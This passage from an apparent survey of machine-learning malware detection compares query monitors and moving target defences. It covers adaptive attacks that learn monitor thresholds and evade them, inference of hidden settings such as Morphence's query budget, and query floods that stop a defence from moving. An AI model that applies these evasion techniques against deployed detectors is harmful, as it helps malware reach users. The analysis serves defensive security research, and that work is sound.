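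Li and colleagues tested it on five attacks that normally take thousands of queries. It detected most of them after 2 to 6 queries, but needed almost 40 to detect one that starts from a different picture. None of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker kept querying after the first rejection. Against the earlier monitor, persistent attackers succeeded at least 78% of the time.

Blacklight works because an image attacker has to keep every version close to the original picture. A malware author can add hundreds of features in code that never runs, so two versions of the same malware may look very different even though they do the same harm.

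### MalProtect

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, designed a monitor for malware detectors that doesn't rely on similarity alone. It keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and gives each new query several scores, based on four kinds of evidence:

- **Distance.** The monitor counts how many features differ between the new query and the most similar earlier one. If two training programs differ in 50 features on average and the new query differs from an earlier one in only 5, the score is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9.
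- **Shared features.** Every working version of the torch app needs permission to send text messages. An unusually large overlap with an earlier query can therefore give an attack away even if the attacker has added many other features.
- **Number of features.** Malware stuffed with benign features may have far more features than a normal program.
- **Unusual combinations.** An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns from the training programs. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of features badly, so a large error is suspicious.

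A small model, either a logistic regression or a neural network, combines the scores and predicts whether an attack is under way. If so, MalProtect returns "malicious" without querying the detector, which looks to the attacker like an ordinary failed attempt.

MalProtect detected the black-box attack after an average of 2 queries on DREBIN, 5 on AndroZoo and 7 on SLEIPNIR, and never let through more than about 18% of the malware. The table shows average evasion rates for the gray-box attack and includes three monitors that use methods from other fields. The first raises an alarm if two queries differ in fewer than ten features. PRADA, originally a defence against people copying a model, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. The third is the monitor by Chen, Carlini and Wagner.

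| Monitor | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest average at any query cap) | 91% | 84% | 94% |
| Fewer than ten differences | 71.3% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| PRADA | 62% | 46.9% | 19.3% |
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | 69.9% | 37.5% | 50.3% |
| MalProtect | 6% | 13% | 5% |

The attacks in this test added a random number of features at each step, which makes it easy to escape a monitor that looks only for near-copies. An attacker who added one feature per query, as in the tests of moving defences, would trigger even the simplest monitor on the second query. Monitoring therefore limits the attacker's choice of step size, because small steps produce queries that are too similar and large ones produce strange programs.

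The autoencoder's comparison with the training data had the most influence on MalProtect's decisions, and the similarity scores had less. So MalProtect works largely by detecting unusual programs rather than sequences of related queries. This helps against an attacker who spreads the queries out. To clear each query from the monitor's history before sending the next, the attacker would have to wait for 10,000 other queries, or about a million for an attack of 100 steps. A busy service might receive a million queries in a day, but the autoencoder could still flag each program on its own. However, new kinds of benign software may also look unusual, and Rashid and Such acknowledge that the monitor may need regular updates.

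With the adversarially trained network behind the monitor, MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the network alone, while PRADA flagged a large number of benign programs. Checking all 10,000 stored queries took up to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the number of queries stored.

Monitoring also requires the defender to see the queries. MalProtect is meant for detectors that run on a remote server. If the detector runs on the user's own computer, an attacker may be able to install a copy, disconnect it from the internet and test malware on it unobserved.

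### Attacks on the monitors

When a monitor rejects a query, the attacker learns that the last two queries were too similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built an adaptive attack that uses this information. The attacker first uses rejections to learn how different the queries must be, then adjusts the attack to take steps of that size. If the monitor still rejects a query, the attacker tries another one.

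Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tested them on four monitors. Against Blacklight, one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 1,540 queries, and from 0% to 100% on ImageNet, using an average of 10,551. They estimate that the queries needed to beat such monitors would cost $1 to $18 at online services' prices. Raising Blacklight's sensitivity didn't stop the attacks.

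One of the four monitors, IIoT-SDA, protects a malware detector for industrial devices. Three of the six adapted attacks succeeded every time, using between 615 and 985 queries on average. But this monitor was already weak, since one ordinary attack succeeded 91% of the time. The detector also reads a program's bytes as an image, and Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label without altering the image too much, whether or not the program still worked. When Rashid and Such tried three image attacks on their own malware detector and reversed every change that broke the rules, none of the samples evaded it.

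MalProtect would be harder to attack in this way, because its alarms look like ordinary verdicts. Rashid and Such tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The attacker added fewer features at a time and removed others, to make the queries differ from each other without looking odd. The evasion rate hardly rose, and sometimes fell, probably because the attacker was removing the features that made the malware look benign.

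This is encouraging, but the attack made little use of what the attacker knew. Someone with full knowledge of MalProtect could run their own copy and submit only the programs that the copy didn't flag. The attack that Rashid and Such describe doesn't include this step. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that only a properly adaptive attacker can reliably measure how well a monitor works, and the attacker in Rashid and Such's test was only partly adaptive.

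### Newer monitors

If attackers take larger steps between queries, a defender can flag queries that are less alike, but this also catches more honest users. For a malware detector, these might include a developer who submits ten versions of the same app. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given false positive rate.

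Several later monitors try to improve this trade-off by comparing pictures better or by looking at more than similarity. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its monitor detected all six adapted attacks it was tested against, within three queries on average, and that none succeeded. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph. It reports good results against the method of Feng and colleagues.

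*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that first looks for similar queries and then examines the scores that the classifier gave them. In an attack, each query depends on previous results, so the scores tend to be related over time. Frames from a surveillance camera may also look alike, but nobody chose them in response to earlier results. The monitor detected up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier monitor. The new monitor also withstood the adaptive method.

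The same idea might work for malware. In the query attack on model A, the attacker sees only verdicts, but the defender can watch the torch app's score fall from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. A steady fall towards "benign" across several similar programs would be suspicious. But Lee and colleagues tested only images, and a false positive rate of 6% could be too high for a malware detector with many users.

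Lee and colleagues also found a way past Blacklight that needs far fewer test queries than the method of Feng and colleagues. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes another way past it, which varies the queries at random so that their fingerprints don't match. Blacklight detected the competing attacks in that paper's test at least 95% of the time.

### Monitoring and movement together

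The MalProtect study seems to be the only one to combine a monitor with moving target defences for malware. Rashid and Such put MalProtect in front of six detectors, including Morphence and StratDef, and the gray-box attack evaded each combination at most about 20% of the time. Most of this protection probably came from the monitor, since attacks evaded Morphence and StratDef much more often without it. MalProtect also usually detected the attack within seven queries, long before Morphence would have changed its models. Rashid and Such ran their adaptive attack and measured false alarms only with the adversarially trained network, so the combinations with moving defences still need both tests.

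In these combinations, the monitor and the moving defence worked separately. Rashid and Such suggest letting an alarm trigger a change of strategy. StratDef would suit this well because it already has strategies for different levels of attack and needs only an estimate of the current level. A defender could also turn on veto voting during an attack and accept its false alarms for that short time. However, an attacker who noticed the change would know that the monitor had raised an alarm, and Feng and colleagues needed little more than that to defeat Blacklight.

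## Can an attacker work out the hidden settings?

The query attacks succeeded even though the attackers didn't know they were facing a moving target. One who knew could plan around the movement, for instance by finishing the attack just before the models change. Rashid and Such therefore tested a way to tell from outside whether a defence moves (fingerprinting) and a way to estimate Morphence's query budget, the number of queries it answers before it replaces its models.

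### Submitting the same program 100 times

A static detector always gives the same program the same verdict, so an attacker can check for a moving target defence by submitting one program many times and seeing whether the verdict changes. Rashid and Such did this with a range of samples, submitting each 100 times.

DeepMTD and MTDeep mostly gave the same verdict each time they were sent the same sample, as did the voting defences, which are static. MTDeep always used the same model in practice, and DeepMTD makes new models only when idle, so a burst of queries is unlikely to catch a change. Morphence also looked static until its query budget ran out. Only StratDef showed signs of changing, with verdicts on the same sample varying by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such don't specify whether these are percentages of samples or of answers.

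Either way, the figures are low for a defence that picks a model again for each query, probably because its models classify most programs the same way. Models A and B both flag the unaltered torch app, so a detector that switches between them returns "malicious" every time. Only B flags the version with three additions, so submitting that version a few times would produce different answers and reveal the switching.

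The most revealing samples are therefore those close to the boundary between benign and malicious. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar method for large language models, called B3IT, which looks for prompts on which a model is nearly tied between several next words and uses them to detect changes in the model. An attacker gets borderline samples as a by-product of trying to evade a malware detector. On AndroZoo, samples that had evaded StratDef once evaded it again only 53.5% of the time when resubmitted. If a sample gets through with that probability at every try, the chance that ten tries all return the same verdict is 0.535¹⁰ + 0.465¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

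### How a moving defence can pass for a static one

The test is less reliable when a defence seldom uses its other models. Suppose a main model answers most queries, another answers with probability e, and the two disagree about the attacker's sample. The chance that n tries show no change is approximately

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.0145, one of StratDef's own probabilities, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 23% chance of seeing no change and mistaking the defence for a static one. The attacker needs 206 tries to reduce that risk to below 5%.

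| How often the other model answers | No change in 10 tries | No change in 100 tries | No change in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1.45% | 86.4% | 23.2% | 0.00005% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures apply only to samples on which the models disagree. If the models disagree about 5% of programs, an attacker who picks 20 programs at random has a 36% chance of picking none that can reveal anything, however often they submit each one. Having several useful samples improves the attacker's chances. With three, each submitted 100 times, the chance of missing a model with e = 0.0145 falls to about 1%.

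Customers of language-model services face the same difficulty if a provider secretly answers some requests with a different model. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the substitution is much harder to detect when it affects only a small share of requests.

An attacker loses little by overlooking a model that the defence rarely uses. In the example, a sample that fools the main model still gets through 98.55% of the time. The mistake matters more to a defender who runs the test to check that a defence moves.

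A changed verdict can also mislead an attacker, because vendors update ordinary detectors too and a single change may be a routine update. In a similar case, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored language models from outside and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (addresses where providers offer a model) and 7 providers. Nobody confirmed them, although one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly.

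*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) evaluates this kind of test by its false alarms, its misses and the number of queries it needs. Rashid and Such report no false alarm or miss rates, so their results show that the test can work but not how often it would.

### Finding Morphence's query budget

To estimate the budget, Rashid and Such submitted one sample 10,000 times to a copy of Morphence with a budget of 1,000. The verdict changed at about 3,000 queries, changed back at about 5,000 and differed again from 7,000 to 8,000. They concluded that the budget was at most 1,000.

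The inference works because Morphence repeats its verdict on a sample until it replaces its pool. If the query budget is Q and the attacker starts with a fresh pool, replacements come after Q, 2Q, 3Q queries and so on. The verdict can change only at these points, though it may not change every time. The distance between any two changes is therefore a multiple of Q. Here the distances are 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000, so Q is at most 1,000.

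Strictly, this gives only an upper limit. A budget of 500 would also allow changes at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000. But it would mean 19 replacements during the test, and the four that altered the verdict would all have fallen on one of the nine multiples of 1,000. If every replacement is equally likely to alter the verdict, the chance of that is

C(9, 4) / C(19, 4) = 126 / 3,876,

or about 3%. So 1,000 is also a good estimate of the budget itself, provided the changes really came at the round thousands that Rashid and Such report.

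How long the attacker has to wait depends on the sample. If a replacement alters the verdict with probability d, the first visible change takes on average

d + 2d(1 − d) + 3d(1 − d)² + … = 1/d

replacements, or Q/d queries. In the experiment, four of the nine replacements altered the verdict, which suggests that d was about 44% for this sample. For comparison, replacing the pool stopped 87% of repeated adversarial examples on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Amich and Eshete. For a program that almost every model recognises, d might be 1% or less.

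| Chance that a replacement alters the verdict | Average queries until the first visible change | Chance of seeing no change in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1,150 | Almost 0 |
| 44% | 2,250 | 0.5% |
| 21% | 4,800 | 12% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 91% |

An attacker who receives ten thousand identical verdicts therefore can't rule out a budget of 1,000. Rashid and Such acknowledge that the sample may be unsuitable, or the budget larger than the number of queries, and suggest checking the result with another sample. Rotating several samples would be more efficient, because every query counts towards the budget whichever program it contains. Ten samples with d = 21% would reveal 91% of replacements if their verdicts changed independently.

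### A test under easy conditions

The experiment used one sample on one copy of one defence. Rashid and Such intend the method for times when the detector has little other work, which an attacker can judge from its response times.

On a busy service, other people's queries use up the budget too. If the attacker sends one query in ten, a budget of 1,000 typically runs out after 90 to 110 of the attacker's own queries. The attacker can still use that estimate to plan an attack while traffic stays steady, but it becomes wrong as soon as traffic rises or falls.

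The test might also be harder in practice, because the budget could be much larger than 1,000 queries. In the earlier example, where a pool takes 10 hours to train and four are in reserve, the smallest safe budget was 90,000 queries. With that budget and d = 44%, the first visible change would take about 200,000 queries on average.

Amich and Eshete point out that the best budget varies with the number of pools in reserve. In the same example, the best budget would be 120,000 queries with three pools and 72,000 with five. A defender who kept adjusting the budget like this would break the regular spacing that the inference depends on.

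### What the attacker would gain

Rashid and Such suggest two ways an attacker could use knowledge of the budget. The attacker could collect all the labels for a surrogate before the pool changes, so that the labels describe a single set of models, or could keep a query attack shorter than the budget. They didn't measure either benefit, as none of their experiments compares an attacker who knows the budget with one who doesn't.

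Their other results suggest that knowing the budget would help an attacker little against this copy of Morphence. A typical query attack of 100 queries has only about a one in ten chance of running into a replacement. Knowing the budget would remove that risk, but the test took 10,000 queries, enough for 100 such attacks. Attackers training surrogates didn't need to know the budget either, since a few hundred labels were often enough and fit easily within it.

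A defence that moves faster loses more protection if an attacker learns when replacements happen. With a budget of 100 queries, a replacement interrupts an 80-query attack about 80% of the time if the attack starts at random, but an attack that starts just after a replacement finishes before the next one. The timing is also easier to discover in a faster defence. With this budget and d = 44%, the first visible change takes only about 225 queries.

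*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) found that a hidden setting was easy to discover, but that knowing it helped an attacker only a little. It studied image classifiers, though, and a different secret: which of five families of neural networks a classifier belonged to. A model trained to guess the family was right 90.4% of the time after 100 queries, compared with 20% for random guessing. Adversarial examples made for the guessed family caused errors on 85.7% of pictures, compared with 82.2% for examples made for several families at once and 100% for an attacker with full access to the classifier.

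### Other secrets that leak through answers

How much an attacker can infer depends on how much information each answer contains. Oh and colleagues also tried to guess 12 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, such as the number of layers and the training method, from the classifiers' answers to 100 ordinary pictures. Their guesses were right 73.4% of the time on average when the classifiers returned a probability for every digit, but only 39.5% when they returned just the most likely digit, not much better than the 34.9% expected by chance. Oh and colleagues could not tell a single network from an ensemble using only the most likely digit.

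The settings of a malware detector that returns only "benign" or "malicious" should be at least as hard to work out by submitting ordinary programs, but specially designed queries can extract more. Oh and colleagues created a single image that let them tell, from the label a network gave it, whether the network had a max-pooling layer, which condenses the picture. They were right 94.8% of the time, but they first had to train thousands of similar networks whose properties they knew.

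Rashid and Such describe their inference of the budget as a case of hyperparameter stealing. The main earlier study, by Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, concerned a different kind of setting. Many training methods choose a model's weights w to minimise

L(w) + λR(w),

where L measures the errors on the training data, R penalises large weights, and the hyperparameter λ sets the balance between them. At the minimum, changing any weight slightly makes almost no difference to the total. If bᵢ is the slope of L for weight i, and aᵢ the slope of R, then

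bᵢ + λaᵢ = 0

for every weight. That gives many equations with one unknown, and the estimate that fits them best is

λ = −Σ aᵢbᵢ / Σ aᵢ².

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with a = (2, 1) and b = (−1.0, −0.6). The first equation gives λ = 0.5, the second gives 0.6, and the best fit is 2.6/5 = 0.52. On real datasets, Wang and Gong estimated λ for several regression methods with less than 0.01% error.

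An attacker who uses the equations needs the training data, the training method and the model's weights, or a stolen copy of the weights. The equations can't be used to find a query budget, because the budget isn't used in training and doesn't affect the weights. An attacker can infer the budget only from when the detector's verdicts change, which doesn't require the training data, the training method or the weights.

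Wang and Gong tried to hide λ by rounding the weights, which helped for some methods but not for others. This remedy doesn't carry over to malware detectors, because a malware verdict is already as coarse as an answer can be, and an attacker could still work out Morphence's budget.

Researchers have also fingerprinted commercial antivirus products. Many of these run a suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer, to see what it does. Malware that recognises the emulator can behave harmlessly inside it. *AVLeak* (Blackthorne, Bulazel and colleagues, 2016) probed four consumer products from outside and found hundreds of recognisable traits. Earlier methods revealed one yes-or-no fact per scan, based on whether the product raised an alarm. AVLeak was at least ten times faster because it also used the malware name that the product reported.

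Vendors update these emulators often, so an attacker who takes the software apart by hand may have to start again after each update. With AVLeak, finding most traits took only a few seconds. Replacing the secret in a moving defence likewise gains little time if an attacker can discover the new one automatically.

### Changing the schedule

Rashid and Such recommend that a defence shouldn't move only in response to users' queries. It could move according to the clock or at random.

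With a fixed timetable, attackers can't trigger a replacement, but they can discover the interval with fewer queries. If the defender replaces the pool every six hours, one query every ten minutes is enough to follow the schedule, or 36 queries per replacement instead of 1,000. The defender also loses an advantage of the query budget, because heavy querying no longer brings the next replacement closer. At a tenth of a second per answer, an attack of 100 queries takes ten seconds and has about a 0.05% chance of running into a replacement.

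Random timing hides the schedule better. Suppose the defender replaces the pool with probability 1/1,000 after each query. The average interval is still 1,000 queries, but an attacker who has just seen a replacement cannot predict the next one. An attack of 100 queries then has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of being interrupted by a replacement, whenever it starts. The attacker can no longer time an attack to be sure of avoiding replacements, but more than 90% of such attacks still finish without one. The defender also needs more pools in reserve, because some replacements will follow each other closely.

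### Choosing a model for each query

Rashid and Such also recommend switching models at each prediction, either randomly or strategically, so that an attacker can't reliably tell how often the verdicts change. If the defence also replaces its pool of models, the replacement is then harder to detect, because it changes how often a sample gets through rather than simply flipping its verdict. Suppose a sample gets through 50% of the time before a replacement and 30% afterwards. A standard statistical test needs about 90 queries before the replacement and 90 after it to detect that difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the verdict simply flipped, one query before and one after would be enough. The longer test fits within a budget of 1,000 queries, but not within a budget of 50.

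Random choice exposes other information. An attacker who resubmits a sample soon sees the verdict change, which shows that the defence moves, and can use the frequency of each verdict to estimate how often the defence uses each model. In the ranked version of StratDef with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, a sample that fools only the least-used model gets through about 17% of the time, compared with about 33% for one that fools only the middle model. After 100 submissions, the typical error in such an estimate is less than 5 percentage points, so the attacker can usually tell the two apart. The Nag Factor also remains, because a sample that is blocked once may get through on a later attempt.

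A study of power grids supports choosing changes at random but also shows the limits of doing so. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), attackers falsify grid measurements, and the defender changes the grid's configuration to expose them. The detection rate fell as attackers collected more past measurements, and it fell most sharply when the defender chose changes by weighing costs against benefits. Choosing at random from a varied set of changes kept the detection rate highest once attackers had many measurements.

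### Repeated submissions and leaked settings

A detector could also store its verdict on each file and repeat it whenever that file comes back. This would defeat both tests as Rashid and Such ran them. But an attacker could submit slightly altered copies instead, and a malicious file that got through once would keep getting through.

Query monitors should easily detect 10,000 identical submissions. For a similar reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and treat them differently. Amich and Eshete considered refusing to answer suspicious users but decided against it, because users are hard to judge by their queries and the detector might turn away legitimate users.

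Rashid and Such advise defenders to assume that the settings will leak. MTDeep's game already assumes that the attacker knows its probabilities. Morphence relies more on the random noise in its students' weights. Amich and Eshete argue that even someone who knew every detail of the method would struggle to reproduce the exact pool of students. But an attacker doesn't need an exact copy if adversarial examples made for similar models also fool the students.

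## Why did some defences barely move, and what does movement cost?

MTDeep and DeepMTD are both designed as moving target defences, but they mostly repeated their verdicts in the fingerprinting tests. MTDeep did so because of the calculation that sets its probabilities, and DeepMTD probably because of its schedule for making new models.

### When the best mixture is a single model

When Rashid and Such ran MTDeep on malware data, the solver that sets the probability of using each of its five neural networks returned only pure strategies, so one network handled every query.

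Sengupta and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. They call a pure strategy MTDeep's worst case and note that it is equivalent to an ordinary classifier. On images, however, the solver had found useful mixed strategies.

As the game with two models showed, mixing networks does not help if the attack that most hurts the best network hurts every other network at least as much. The solver then uses only the best network. It chose pure strategies on the malware data, which suggests that the five networks shared their worst weakness.

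Forcing MTDeep to pick networks at random would therefore not have fixed it, because some queries would have gone to networks that were no better under the worst attack. Random selection might have helped against attacks missing from the solver's table, but finding models with different weaknesses is a more promising remedy.

### Waiting for an idle moment

DeepMTD's verdicts can change only when new students replace old ones, which has to wait until the computer is idle. A car charging overnight is idle for hours, but a malware detector on a busy mail server may never be. A detector in a laboratory test also gets no idle time if queries arrive without a break. DeepMTD's verdicts varied so little that Rashid and Such suspect it was not regenerating its students effectively.

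Ryan and colleagues reply that it is unclear how often, if at all, the test renewed DeepMTD's models. The objection is fair, because Rashid and Such list the noise intensity, the number of students and the agreement threshold, but no renewal interval. Their results may therefore describe DeepMTD without any renewal. The objection doesn't apply to MTDeep, which has no renewal step.

Ryan and colleagues also object that the comparison used the original version of each design and left out much-improved successors and a recent defence built for Android malware. The results therefore count against the particular designs tested more than against moving target defences in general.

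Even regular renewal might change few of DeepMTD's verdicts, because voting evens out differences between students. Suppose an altered program has an 80% chance of fooling each new student, independently of the others. At the threshold Rashid and Such used, it passes if at least 13 of the 20 students label it benign, which happens 97% of the time. Replacing all 20 would usually not change the verdict. A program with a 20% chance of fooling each student would almost never pass, before or after a replacement. Renewal mainly affects programs between these extremes.

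### One model for 68 queries out of 69

StratDef picks a model at random for every query, so it doesn't need idle time to move. But the probabilities can be very uneven. In one configuration from the StratDef paper, designed for Android and a strong attacker, one model has a probability of 0.985507 and another has 0.014493, or about one query in 69. The other seven models in the pool are never picked. Both models in use are decision trees, one with adversarial training and the other with a defence that blanks out random features.

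Ryan and colleagues highlighted this configuration because they expect defenders to prepare for strong attackers and intense attacks, as StratDef does by default. However, it chooses its pool by the "best" method, while the 2025 comparison used "variety".

The table shows several strategies that Rashid and Such published for the case where every input is an attack. The last column is the chance that two queries in a row reach different models, 1 − Σ pᵢ².

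| Pool and method | Data | Attacker | Probabilities of the models in use | Chance of a different model next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, game-theoretic | DREBIN | Strong | 98.6%, 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Variety, game-theoretic | DREBIN | Weak | 89.8%, 10.2% | 18.4% |
| Best, game-theoretic | SLEIPNIR | Medium | 33.3% each for three models | 66.7% |
| Best, ranked | DREBIN | Strong | 33.3%, 26.7%, 20%, 13.3%, 6.7% | 75.6% |
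| Variety, ranked | DREBIN | Random mix of attacks | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 70% |

The game-theoretic method selects models the most unevenly and can concentrate on the ones that do best against the simulated attacks. Against the strong attacker, it never used more than 30% of the models selected for the pool. Rashid and Such list its pure strategies as a limitation.

The 68/69 configuration also shows that movement may contribute little to a moving defence's performance. Nearly all the protection here comes from having picked a good main decision tree. If the defender always used that tree, the detection rate would change by less than 1.5 percentage points, even if the other tree were always right or always wrong.

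### How often does the same sample get through again?

After the black-box surrogate attack, the average repeat evasion rate (the share of 100 submissions of one sample that evade detection) was 100% for every defence except StratDef. Rashid and Such report rates for StratDef of 95% on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo.

These averages varied with the number of samples used to train the surrogates. The lowest was 87% on DREBIN, 44% on SLEIPNIR and zero on AndroZoo. Hardly any AndroZoo samples evaded StratDef in the first place, so the average for that dataset is based on only a few.

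What these rates mean depends on whether the attacker needs only one success or wants to send the same file to many victims. The table assumes that every submission has the same chance of success and that the defence makes a new draw each time.

| Repeat evasion rate | At least one success in three tries | Expected successes in ten tries | Success in all ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
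| 95% (DREBIN) | 99.99% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 65.4% (AndroZoo) | 96% | 6.5 | 1.4% |
| 53% (SLEIPNIR) | 90% | 5.3 | 0.2% |

On SLEIPNIR, StratDef roughly halves the value of a sample to an attacker who reuses it, but an attacker who can try three times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On DREBIN, StratDef makes little difference to either attacker.

An average can hide large differences between samples. A success rate of 53% could mean that every sample works about half the time, or that about half always work and the rest almost never do. In the second case, resubmitting a failed sample would rarely help, and the attacker would do better to try another. With three models, each equally likely to be used, a sample's true rate can be 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on how many it evades.

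The SLEIPNIR rate also indicates that the tested version of StratDef did not use one model for 68 out of 69 queries. If it had, a sample that fooled just one model would have got through 98.6% of the time if that was the main model and 1.4% of the time otherwise, and the attacker would mostly have found samples that fooled the main model. The DREBIN rate could come from favouring one model heavily, or equally from samples that fool most of the pool.

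A repeat evasion rate of 100% may mean that the defence did not move, or that it moved between models that the sample fools equally well. The measure also covers too few submissions for Morphence, which rarely replaces its models within 100 submissions. Even if every replacement stopped the sample, the average repeat evasion rate would still be about 95%.

### Variety or movement?

More models did not mean better protection. DeepMTD had the largest stated number of models and was among the easiest defences to evade.

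| Defence | Models | How they differ | Movement in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 | Noise added to one neural network, then retraining | Little or none |
| MTDeep | 5 | Separate neural networks | None |
| Morphence | 4 | Noise added to one base model, then retraining, with adversarial training for 3 | After every 1,000 queries |
| StratDef | The top model from each family at each attack intensity | Different families and different built-in defences | At every query |
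| Majority and veto voting | The same models as StratDef | As for StratDef | None |

Rashid and Such conclude that pools with several families of models seem to perform better, and recommend adding random forests and support vector machines to neural networks. This is reasonable for StratDef. They say Morphence also uses models beyond neural networks, but in the published design all of its student models are derived from a single base model. Morphence's better results may be due more to adversarial training.

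The study can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of movement, because StratDef has both. Testing movement without variety would require another defence that switches among models of one family at every query. MTDeep was meant to work this way, but in practice it used only one network.

Variety can help without movement, as veto voting showed against query attacks on DREBIN, but majority voting did much worse with the same models.

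Comparing StratDef with majority voting doesn't isolate the effect of movement either. In majority voting, every model in the pool gets a vote, including weak ones, whereas the game-theoretic version of StratDef can leave most of them unused. If StratDef does better, it may be because it avoids the weak models. A fairer comparison would include StratDef's most-used model on its own and a vote weighted by the probabilities with which StratDef selects each model.

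### What resistance costs in false alarms

Rashid and Such also measured false positives, because a detector that flagged every file would be impossible to evade but useless. They sent each defence more than 1,000 queries at each of several attack intensities, with adversarial examples making up 10% to 90% of the queries. The rest were split equally between benign programs and unaltered malware.

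Veto voting and Morphence were accurate, particularly on SLEIPNIR, but raised more false alarms at every attack intensity. Veto voting's false positive rate was much higher than that of most other defences, while StratDef balanced accuracy and false alarms better. The false positive rates are less precise for intense attacks. When 90% of 1,000 queries are adversarial, only about 50 are benign, so one more false alarm raises the rate by about two percentage points.

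In the earlier StratDef experiments, Rashid and Such found false positive rates of up to 25% for veto voting on DREBIN. At that rate, veto voting would block about 50 of a user's 200 harmless apps.

The way a defence combines its models explains much of this. Let fᵢ be the false positive rate of model i and pᵢ the probability of using it. A random draw has a false positive rate of

Σ pᵢ fᵢ,

which is a weighted average and can't exceed the rate of the worst model. If the defence raises the alarm whenever any model does, every model's mistakes count. The combined rate is at least that of the worst model and at most

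Σ fᵢ,

capped at 100%. It reaches the sum if no two models ever flag the same benign program. If their mistakes are independent, it is 1 − Π(1 − fᵢ).

For example, suppose five models each flag 4% of benign programs:

| Rule | All make the same mistakes | Mistakes are independent | No two share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Majority vote | 4% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Alarm if any model flags it | 4% | 18.5% | 20% |

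Under veto voting, models with different weaknesses are harder to fool all at once, but they may also make different mistakes on benign programs, which would push the false positive rate towards the sum of the models' individual rates. Under majority voting, those mistakes tend to be outvoted, but an attacker has to fool only a majority of the models.

Drawing a model at random keeps the false-positive rate low only for a single scan. Suppose a detector draws one of three models with equal probability for each daily scan, and one of the three wrongly flags a company's accounting program. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten days is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. If the detector permanently blocks a program after one alarm, random draws eventually produce almost the same false positives as veto voting.

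Morphence's false alarms need another explanation, since it returns the answer of its most confident student. Three of its four students had adversarial training, and in the StratDef experiments some models with heavy adversarial training also raised more false alarms. Morphence's false alarms may therefore come from the training rather than the movement.

### Running many models

DeepMTD and voting run every model on every file, so the work grows in proportion to the number of models. Song and colleagues found that running the students at the same time on their small computer saved little time. Running them one after another and stopping once enough had agreed made classification up to five times faster, with similar accuracy and protection. With 20 students, a fivefold speedup means a typical image needs about four of them. The speedup may be smaller for malware, because agreement among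 a few models is weaker evidence when there are only two labels.

StratDef runs one model per file. Rashid and Such found that it predicted about as fast as single models and, on average, faster than an adversarially trained random forest. Voting took longer because every model had to finish first. Voting also used the most memory, with one model in the Windows pool needing more than 0.7 gigabytes.

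StratDef is efficient partly because its strategies use few models. It loads only those with a probability above zero, which are two of the nine in the 68/69 configuration. Drawing more evenly from all nine would still run one model per file, but would keep more models in memory.

### Rebuilding models and surviving a flood

Defences that replace their models also have to train new ones. DeepMTD took 45 minutes to train 20 student models to recognise road signs, but this is only a rough guide to the time malware detectors would need, since the training set was about 35,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The device also has to store the training data, which Ryan and colleagues describe as bulky and difficult to keep current.

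Ryan and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the time needed to rebuild models. If a flood of queries uses up Morphence's budget before new models are ready, the simplest response is to keep the old ones for longer. The detector then continues to work but stops moving during the attack.

Suppose a detector answers ten queries a second, replaces its pool after 1,000 queries and has four pools in reserve. Training a new pool takes 45 minutes. Under a constant flood of queries, each pool lasts 100 seconds, so the current pool and the reserves last just over eight minutes. If training began when the flood did, the detector has to use its last pool for almost 37 minutes longer than planned. It answers about 22,000 queries in those extra minutes, and a typical query attack needs about 100.

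A larger reserve only delays the problem. If the detector trains one pool at a time, it can't keep replacing pools faster than one every 45 minutes. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it can sustain only one query every 2.7 seconds. The flood of queries may also slow training. If queries take 90% of the processor's time, a 45-minute training job takes seven and a half hours.

DeepMTD is even easier to freeze. An attacker doesn't have to exhaust a reserve, just keep the computer busy.

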